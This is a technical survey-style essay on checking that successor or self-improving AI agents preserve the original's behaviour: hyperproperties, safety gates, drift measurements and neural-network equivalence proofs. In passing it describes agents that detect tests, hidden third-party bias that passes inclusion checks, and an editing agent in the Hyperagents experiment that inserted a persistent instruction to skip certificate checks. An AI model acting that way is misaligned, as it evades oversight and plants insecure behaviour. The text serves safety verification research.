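| any continuation, like an undefined error in C | It can do anything after borrowing once. |

The original's behaviour doesn't settle this choice, because the original never had the option. Judging by results doesn't solve the problem either if the goal counts only the customers served, because a successor that borrows and never returns anything would still get the highest score. The designers would have to extend the goal to cover debts to other shops.

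New concepts raise the same difficulty. Suppose the original divides requests into urgent and not urgent, while the successor rates urgency from 0 to 9. Abate and colleagues give the similar example of a compiler that represents "false" by 0 and "true" by any positive number. The mathematics works equally well with different relations between the ratings and the original's two categories. If "urgent" means a rating above 0, the requirement that urgent requests get B applies to nine of the ten ratings. If it means a rating of 5 or more, requests rated 1 to 4 don't have to get B.

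A badly chosen relation can make the claim trivially true. If every source trace matches every target trace, every compiler counts as correct. Abate and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a source trace s matches a target trace t if some program can produce s and its compiled version can produce t. Every compiler counts as correct under this relation too. The same mistake with agents would be to match two runs only because one came from the original and the other from its successor.

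To find out what a relation guarantees, Abate and colleagues translate requirements in both directions:

- A requirement P on the source becomes a requirement on the target. A target trace meets it if at least one matching source trace is in P.
- A requirement Q on the target becomes a requirement on the source. A source trace meets it if all matching target traces are in Q.

They prove that a compiler is correct relative to ~ if and only if, whenever a program satisfies a requirement P, its compiled version satisfies the translation of P. The corresponding statement about Q is also equivalent to correctness.

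These translations show designers which requirements they would lose. Suppose the relation lets the successor borrow at any time, and we want to prove that it never does. Translated back to the original, "never borrows" becomes a requirement that no trace meets, so nothing we prove about the original can establish that the successor never borrows. Requirements can also be lost when translated from the original to the successor. In one of Abate and colleagues' examples, the source program can send the nested pair (4, (6, (5, 7))) as one action, and the compiled program sends the four numbers one at a time. A ban on this nesting becomes a requirement that every target trace meets, because the same four numbers could have come from a permitted nesting.

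### A successor with fewer options

Even if both agents have the same vocabulary, a successor can differ from the original in a way that inclusion doesn't detect. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If we remove behaviours until the system always outputs the secret bit, every remaining trace was possible before, but the output now reveals the secret.

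To adapt this to agents, suppose the original agent may order from either of two suppliers, P and Q, and its goal doesn't favour either. A third party wants the order to go to P in some runs and Q in others. The successor always picks the supplier the third party wants.

| Third party wants | Original may choose | Successor chooses |
|---|---|---|
| P | P or Q | P |
| Q | P or Q | Q |

The original could have made each of the successor's choices, so the successor passes the inclusion test. It also achieves the original's goal equally well. If the original chooses by tossing a coin and the third party wants P half the time, they also make each choice equally often. But only the successor's choices depend on what the third party wants.

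A hyperproperty can express the missing requirement, as long as the states record the third party's wishes. Among the runs of a single agent, we require:

For all runs π and π′, there is a run π″ with the same wish as π and the same supplier as π′.

The original satisfies this, but the successor doesn't because it has no run in which the third party wants P and the order goes to Q.

A hyperproperty is **subset-closed** if it still holds whenever we remove traces from a system that satisfies it. Clarkson and Schneider show that these are exactly the hyperproperties for which refinement is always safe. Besides all lifted trace properties and all hypersafety, they include every requirement that HyperLTL can express with only "for all" quantifiers, such as the version of behaviour preservation with G. A requirement with "there exists" may fail because the run it needs has gone:

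| Requirement | Remove runs of the original | Remove runs of the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers while the requests agree | still holds | still holds |
| Every successor run has a match in the original | can fail | still holds |
| The successor keeps all the original's options | still holds | can fail |
| The successor's choice of supplier is independent of the third party | still holds | can fail |
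| The successor's average score is at least as high | can fail | can fail |

The designers can protect the choice of supplier with the stronger requirement that any two runs with the same stock and demand use the same suppliers, whatever the third party wants. This requirement has only "for all" quantifiers, so an agent that meets it will still meet it after behaviours are removed. But the original agent chooses freely, so it would fail. The designers would first have to fix how it chooses, for instance by having it alternate between P and Q.

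Subset-closed requirements also survive a change of vocabulary, in translated form. Abate and colleagues prove that a compiler that is correct relative to ~ preserves all of them, but the translation may be weaker than the original requirement. In their example, a source program's public outputs don't depend on its secrets, and the target traces also record how long each run takes. If ~ ignores time, a correct compiler may produce a program that takes 42 units of time with one secret and 43 with another. An attacker with a clock can then learn the secret. For the same reason, people who time the answers could tell when a faster successor has taken over, even if its answers are identical.

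### Exact and approximate comparisons along a chain

If each successor gives exactly the same answers as its predecessor, the fiftieth gives the same answers as the original. Inclusion also passes along a chain, so if every run of each successor was possible for its predecessor, every run of the fiftieth was possible for the original. But each successor may have fewer possible runs than the one before, until only a few of the original's remain.

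Tolerance doesn't pass along a chain. Suppose each successor may disagree with its predecessor on 1% of requests. If each one changes its answers to a new 1%, the fiftieth disagrees with the original on

50 × 0.01 = 0.5

or half of all requests, and no test along the way has failed. This is the worst case. If each change instead moved a score up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical distance after 50 changes would be about 0.01 × √50, or 0.07. But developers rarely choose changes at random. If they always pick the fastest candidate that passes, and speed costs a little accuracy, the losses are likely to add up.

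The simplest solution is to compare every successor with the original. The difference then stays within 0.01 however long the chain is, but someone has to keep the original, and improvements have to fit within the same 0.01. The designers could instead halve the tolerance with each successor, so the total difference never exceeds 0.02. By the twentieth successor, the tolerance would be about 2 in 100 million, which is too small for most tests to measure.

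Small changes in meaning can also add up. If each successor's idea of "urgent" covers 99% of the cases its predecessor's covered and adds none, the fiftieth covers only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of what the original meant. *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers* (2023) addresses a similar problem for programs that pass through several compilers. Each compiler has its own trace relation, so the meaning of a requirement changes with every translation. The paper therefore relates each language's traces to one general trace model, which serves as the "ground truth" for what the requirements mean. Designers of a chain of agents would similarly relate each successor's vocabulary to one fixed description of what they care about.

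### Gates that must keep working

So far, we have assumed that the tests never make mistakes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an agent that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens makes two demands:

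- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

A low error rate isn't enough. Suppose that every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent. With a constant error rate of 0.01, the chance that the gate makes no mistake in 500 proposals is less than 1%. If the error rate on the nth proposal is 0.01/n², the rates add up to about 0.016, and the chance that the gate never makes a mistake is about 98%. A finite sum only leaves some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, so Scrivens overstates the result in one place by saying it makes the system "almost surely safe". The second demand excludes gates that reject everything.

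Scrivens proves that no gate of a certain kind can meet both demands, under these assumptions:

- The gate looks at features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap, so if it could ever accept a safe change, it could also accept an unsafe one.
- The two distributions aren't too different, as measured by a quantity called Rényi divergence.
- The distributions stay the same over time, and the parameters vary continuously.
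- The error rate is at most c/nᵖ, for some constants c and p with p > 1.

The proof uses the inequality

aₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C and β are constants and β is between 0 and 1. The assumption about Rényi divergence guarantees that we can choose β so that pβ is more than 1. For example, if δₙ = 0.01/n² and β = 3/4, then aₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^1.5. These numbers have a finite sum, so the gate is expected to accept only finitely many useful changes.

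Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality is standard and that the result doesn't cover every case. If δₙ is proportional to 1/(n ln² n), the error rates still have a finite sum, but they fall so slowly that the best gate might meet both demands. For a finite number of changes, a separate theorem limits the sum of the acceptance rates for safe changes. With two bell curves one standard deviation apart and error rates that add up to 1, that sum is at most 9.2 over 100 changes and at most about 87 over a million.

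A gate can avoid this result by accepting only changes that are proven safe. Suppose we have verified that a robot always stays at least a distance m from any obstacle. Suppose also that changing its parameters by an amount d moves its path by at most L · d. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe. A gate that accepts only these changes makes no mistakes and can keep accepting them forever.

Both kinds of gate accept some region of possible changes, although Scrivens describes the difference as one between classifying changes and verifying them. The verifying gate has an advantage because its region contains only safe changes, so the assumption of overlap is false there. The region is also centred on the agent that someone verified. The gate may accept infinitely many changes, but they never take the agent further than m/L from that centre. A chain that keeps improving therefore needs new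 proofs, each verifying a new centre.

Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe, although "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, less than doubled. The value of L was an estimate, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate is large enough.

The theorem leaves the definition of "safe" to the designers. If they define it as "within 0.01 of the predecessor", even a gate that never makes a mistake allows the drift to 0.5.

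### Measured drift over repeated updates

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured how a language model's answers changed over up to 20 rounds of self-improvement. They gave Qwen3-8B 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. After each round, they used an evaluation of the answer to write a prompt asking for a better one. They scored the new answer's distance from the initial model's answer in meaning, statistical distribution, structure and word choice. Because they always compared with the initial model, they could detect a large change even if it built up through many small ones.

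The distance rose early and levelled off within three to five rounds, though it tended to rise over the rounds in 68 of the 189 tasks. The distance averaged 0.32 for programming, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness, and quality improved by 18.3%, 16.8% and 3.8% respectively.

This is limited evidence that drift stays small. Sahoo and colleagues stopped a task if the distance exceeded a threshold of about 0.44, so the averages stayed below it partly by design. They didn't run the tasks without these safeguards for comparison. They also report in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did, both times giving the count as 173 of 189. The score measures how different an answer is, not whether it is worse, so correcting a wrong answer also counts as drift. A separate check found 170 constraint violations, all in the truthfulness tasks, and just over half were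 fabrications.

The rounds also differ from a chain of successors because the model was revising its answer to a single task, not building another agent. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites the study as evidence of shifts over "a limited sequence of updates". The survey leaves open what happens over longer sequences when the system also revises its method of improvement.

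The survey also describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which a single bad change persisted. They used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both another agent and its own editing procedure. Some tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, and the editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Comparing each version with its predecessor could reveal the instruction only in the round when it appeared, because afterwards both versions had it. Comparing each version with the original could reveal it in every later round as well.

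## What can be decided, proved or observed

If the designers have a complete finite model of both the original agent and its successor, an algorithm can compare them and give a definite answer. For arbitrary programs, no algorithm gives the right answer every time. If the agents are neural networks, the designers may be able to prove that the two networks' outputs stay close. For a deployed agent, they may only have records of what it did.

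### Two questions about a formula

**Model checking** is the problem of deciding whether a given finite system satisfies a formula, while **satisfiability** is the problem of deciding whether any system does. Designers need model checking to examine a particular successor. Satisfiability helps them find out whether their requirements contradict each other, or whether one requirement A implies another requirement B, which is true exactly when no system satisfies "A and not B".

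Model checking and satisfiability are equally hard for LTL, but their difficulty differs greatly for HyperLTL. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) lists HyperLTL model checking as TOWER-complete and satisfiability as Σ¹₁-complete. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

TOWER is the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height may grow with the input. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has nearly 20,000 digits. Each switch between "for all" and "there exists" in a formula can add a level to the tower, because the standard algorithm may have to build an exponentially larger automaton. Formulas that use only "for all" or only "there exists" avoid this growth.

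Σ¹₁ is a class of problems, some of them undecidable, for which a "yes" answer amounts to a statement of the form "there are sets of natural numbers such that…", where the rest of the statement quantifies only over numbers. HyperLTL satisfiability is in Σ¹₁ because every satisfiable formula has a model with countably many traces, which sets of numbers can encode. If we ask only for a finite-state system, the problem is still undecidable but much easier, because a program can model-check every finite-state system in turn. The program will find a suitable system if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever.

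### Where behaviour preservation falls

The formula with W, which requires the same answers until the requests differ, has two "for all" quantifiers and no "there exists", so model checking reduces to checking an LTL formula on the combined system. If the original's model has m states and the successor's has k, the combined system has at most m × k pairs of states. Two models with a thousand states each give at most a million pairs, which are easy to check. But an agent with 40 bits of memory can have about a trillion states, and two such agents can have about 10²⁴ pairs.

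Checking that every successor run has a match among the original's runs takes more computation. The original's free choices are unknown, so the checker may have to track the set of states the original could be in. With 20 states there are about a million such sets, and with 100 there are more than 10³⁰. The strategy methods described earlier can avoid this if someone finds a winning strategy.

For satisfiability, the order of the quantifiers matters. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic*, report that the problem is decidable if every "there exists" comes before every "for all", and that allowing "for all, there exists" makes it undecidable. The formula with W is decidable, but its satisfiability is uninteresting, because a system with a single trace satisfies it trivially. It's more useful to ask how the requirements are related:

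- Does "same answers while the requests agree" imply "every successor run has a match"? A counterexample would need one successor run that differs from all the original's runs, so the question stays in the decidable part. The answer is no, because the original may never receive the successor's requests.
- Does the second requirement imply the first? This question contains "for all, there exists", so no general algorithm covers it. Here, though, we already know that the answer is no, since an exact copy of an original with free choices meets the second requirement but not the first.

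Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool, FOLHyper, translates the question of whether a HyperLTL formula is satisfiable into first-order logic and passes it to existing theorem provers. It is the first tool that can prove a HyperLTL formula unsatisfiable whatever the order of its quantifiers, although it can't succeed every time. If the part of the formula after the quantifiers isn't a safety property, the translation also needs integer arithmetic, and current solvers often fail.

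### More expressive logics and simpler models

Logics that can compare agents running at different speeds are much harder to check. *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2025) studies two such extensions of HyperLTL. With stuttering, the temporal operators skip to the next state in which something relevant changes. With contexts, time can advance on only some of the traces.

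| Logic | Can any system satisfy the formula? | Does this finite system satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| HyperLTL | Σ¹₁-complete | TOWER-complete |
| HyperLTL with stuttering or contexts | Σ¹₁-complete | as hard as second-order arithmetic |
| Asynchronous HyperLTL with "for some trajectory" | Σ¹₁-complete | as hard as second-order arithmetic |
| Second-order HyperLTL | as hard as third-order arithmetic | as hard as third-order arithmetic |

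"As hard as second-order arithmetic" means as hard as deciding the truth of every statement about natural numbers and sets of them. Third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets. In the middle two rows, checking a given system is harder than deciding whether any system satisfies the property. This is because countably many traces are enough for satisfiability, while a finite system can have uncountably many. The request-and-answer agent, for example, has at least one trace for every infinite sequence of x and y.

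The formula that ignored differences in speed belongs to the third row. No algorithm handles the whole logic, but the formula may still be decidable for some pairs of agents. Some fragments are easier. For example, Regaud and Zimmermann list a "simple" form of the stuttering logic whose model checking is TOWER-complete, like HyperLTL's.

Simpler models make checking even easier. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, consider models in which only final states repeat. In a tree-shaped model, paths never merge after they separate, while in an acyclic model they may. A tree with 1,000 final states has 1,000 traces. An acyclic model with only 40 states, arranged in 20 layers of two, can have over a million traces, so it saves space but can take far longer to check.

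HyperLTL model checking takes much less computation on trees and acyclic models. The effect is greatest for second-order HyperLTL, which can quantify over sets of traces and so express common knowledge, for instance that two operators know the successor has taken over, both know that they both know, and so on. Model checking for this logic is undecidable in general, but as the model grows, it needs only polynomial memory on trees and at most exponential memory on acyclic models. If the formula builds each set step by step from a fixed rule, the running time is polynomial on trees and exponential on acyclic models.

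### What current tools handle

*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) starts from the limits of existing tools. MCHyper automatically checks formulas with only one kind of quantifier, but when a formula mixes "for all" and "there exists", users have to supply the matching runs for the "there exists". HyperQB can handle mixed quantifiers, but it examines only finite beginnings of runs. Both tools require users to describe the system at a very low level, for instance as a circuit or state machine.

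Macedo and Pacheco's tool accepts descriptions in Alloy, a more convenient modelling language. In their example, reviewers send verdicts on articles to an editor, who makes the decisions. Macedo and Pacheco require that any two runs with the same assignments and reviews for one reviewer's articles also have the same decisions on those articles. With up to three reviewers and three articles, an editor who always takes the most favourable verdict meets this requirement. An editor who picks freely among an article's verdicts fails it, and the tool displays two runs with different choices. This second editor meets a weaker requirement that uses "there exists", but an editor who may copy a verdict from any article does not.

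The two requirements treat free choice just as the two formulas for behaviour preservation do. A positive result covers only the sizes checked, so it may not hold if a fourth reviewer is added.

### Proofs about pairs of neural networks

Developers often replace a trained network with a smaller version, by removing connections (pruning) or rounding the weights (quantization). A verifier can't compare the two on every input one by one, because the inputs are usually numbers, but researchers have developed methods to prove that the two behave alike.

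The simplest approach, which is to calculate the range of each network's outputs and compare the ranges, works badly. Suppose a layer multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 2 in the original and by 1.99 in the successor. The outputs lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 1.99, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 2. But both layers receive the same input, so the real difference is at most 0.01. *Differential verification* follows this difference from layer to layer. If the layers have weights W and W′ and receive inputs v and v′, then

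Wv − W′v′ = (W − W′)v + W′(v − v′)

The first term is new disagreement from this layer, and the second is disagreement carried over from earlier layers. Both stay small if the weights are similar. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the advantage of tracking the difference with two copies of the same network. Tracking proves that the difference is exactly zero, while analysing each copy separately accumulates errors.

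Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use this method in a tool called VeryDiff. They consider three kinds of agreement:

- *ε-equivalence*: for every input in a region, the outputs differ by less than ε.
- *Top-1 equivalence*: both networks give the highest score to the same answer.
- *Confidence-based equivalence*: they choose the same answer whenever the original's confidence is at least δ.

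Small differences in scores can still change the answer if the original's two best scores are nearly equal. Top-1 equivalence rules this out, but it usually fails on large regions because pruning almost always changes some answers. The confidence-based version excludes inputs where the best scores are nearly equal. At a confidence of 0.9, the original's chosen answer leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If no score changes by more than 1 point, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so the answer stays the same. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the original's confidence, and the successor can do anything when the original is unsure.

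Proving either of the first two kinds of agreement is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A single input can show a disagreement, but every known method may need exponential time in the worst case to prove there is none. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speedup was more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons with other tools, and 4.5 times in the ninth. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, its median speedup over a leading general verifier was more than 300 times. It certified over four times as many cases of confidence-based equivalence as that verifier, but tracking the difference didn't help for Top-1 equivalence.

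In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) accept a successor if its output stays within ε of the original's on at least a share γ of the inputs. They report larger certified regions than earlier methods on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, and on two standard small-image datasets.

The certificates can greatly understate the share of inputs that are safe. In one example, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. With a tolerance of 0.5, an older method certifies 13.9% of inputs and the newer one certifies 23.6%. But those two bounds guarantee that the difference is within the tolerance whenever x is at least −0.56, which is about 78% of inputs. This direct calculation is easy with one input variable but difficult with many, so the newer method uses general inequalities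 instead. The share γ measures how much of the input region is safe, not how often users will send those inputs or how bad a mistake would be.

All this is still far from a proof about a deployed agent. A language model can have billions of weights, and an agent built on one receives long histories and calls other programs. If developers train the successor from scratch, its weights won't resemble the original's, and differential verification loses its main advantage. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to networks in which polynomials replace the usual activation functions, but it too relies on matching architectures and similar weights. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify its compressed version. This works better for quantization than for pruning, and according to the paper, the running times may not be satisfactory.

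Even a valid proof may not apply to the program that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that verifiers usually reason about exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round their results and may give different outputs in different computing environments. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different results.

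### What recorded runs can show

A record of the successor's answers can't by itself refute the claim that the successor preserves the original's behaviour. Someone also has to run the original on the same requests or work out its answers from a known policy. A single disagreement then refutes the claim.

But no number of agreeing pairs proves the claim. There are over a million sequences of 20 requests, and the successor might differ on only one of them, or only from round 21 onward. Still, if 3,000 independent paired tests show no disagreement, we can be about 95% confident that disagreements occur in fewer than one test in a thousand, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. This estimate applies only to runs like those in the tests, and it fails if the successor can detect a test, as the Volkswagen programs could.

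When agents choose at random, testers also have to compare runs of the original with each other. If two such runs disagree on 10% of requests, a 10% disagreement between the original and the successor is no evidence of a change. Testers therefore have to compare how often the original and the successor give each answer.

Paired runs must also start from the same state. This is easy if testers can restore a saved copy of the agent and its surroundings, but much harder once users and other programs have reacted to the successor. Testers can still query the original about the successor's history, but that misses some failures, as the cut alarm wire showed.

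A monitor can automate these comparisons by storing the runs seen so far and model checking the growing collection, as Finkbeiner and colleagues describe. Storing the runs as a tree saves space, and storing them as an acyclic graph saves more. For a formula with only "for all" quantifiers, a violation is final. For the requirement that every successor run have a match, the verdict can change in either direction, because a new successor run may have no match in the records and the original agent may later produce a match.

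### Programs with no limits

If the successor can be any program, then by Rice's theorem (1953) no algorithm can decide in every case whether the function the successor computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Preservation remains undecidable even if the successor must answer promptly. For any program M, a successor can run one step of M in each round and answer as the original would until M stops, then answer A from then on. Each answer takes little time, but the successor preserves the original's behaviour if and only if M never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every M. The example depends on unlimited memory. With a fixed amount, the successor would be a finite system, and model checking would determine whether it preserves the original's behaviour.

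Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates. They want it to be reliable, meaning that it never accepts an update that isn't an improvement, and complete, meaning that it never rejects one that is. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. They show that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both:

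1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Build a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, and if the gate rejects, q outputs 1. (A theorem of Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)
3. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If it rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement. The gate is wrong either way.

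The theorem is about strict improvement, but the construction also works for value preservation, where the successor only has to do at least as well. We let p output 1 instead. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program that does worse than p, and if it rejects q, it has rejected one that does as well as p.

Moser and colleagues also rule out some obvious remedies. Letting the gate decide partly at random, with an error rate of at most one third, doesn't help, because a deterministic gate could simulate every outcome of the coin tosses and choose the more likely decision. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to build, but q still exists. Asking only for some improvement from a list of proposals isn't enough either, because the list can contain a program like q.

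The result assumes that the gate must judge every possible pair of programs correctly. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. Neither does one that accepts an update only with a valid proof, though it will miss infinitely many improvements. The theorem also covers only fully automatic gates, not ones that consult a person.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a safety property will survive an agent's next modification. In the paper's model, a fixed, computable update rule turns each program into its successor. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

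The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. If two programs compute the same function, their successors must also compute the same function as each other, which needn't be true of an agent that edits its own code. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, although many safety requirements would allow it. The update rule must also turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't cover rules that always preserve safety.

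Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know the current program is safe, but this doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, "safe" means that the program gives an output for every input, and the update rule produces a successor that gives an output for at most one input. The successor of a safe program is then never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose that on any input, the successor searches through the old program's outputs for a 1 and stops if it finds one. The successor is then safe only if the old program outputs 1 for some input, which no algorithm can decide in general, even for safe programs. So the claim that only an agent that has stopped changing can have lasting, algorithmically certified safety is too broad.

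### What bounded evaluation restores

Limiting evaluation restores the guarantees in a weaker form. Moser and colleagues let the gate run each program for at most T steps and count an output only if it appears in that time. They also limit the number of proposals and the time allowed to generate each one. The gate can then test every proposal, and it will find an improvement in the bounded score if any proposal offers one. The earlier trick fails because the gate itself takes more than T steps to run, so q can't finish running it in time.

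For agents that interact with an environment, a limit on the number of rounds isn't enough. Moser and colleagues also assume finitely many actions and observations, probabilities and rewards that a computer can calculate exactly, and a limit on computation per step.

What the gate guarantees is the score within the time limit, and the true score may move the other way. In their construction, each update makes one slow success fast and gives up another slow success entirely. With ten tasks, the scores develop like this:

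| Accepted updates | Fast successes (bounded score) | Slow successes | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Comparing every version with the original stopped small tolerances from adding up, but it doesn't help here, because the fifth successor beats the original 5 to 0 under the same time limit. The loss shows only under a longer limit. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the short limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the agent adapts its proposals to that schedule.
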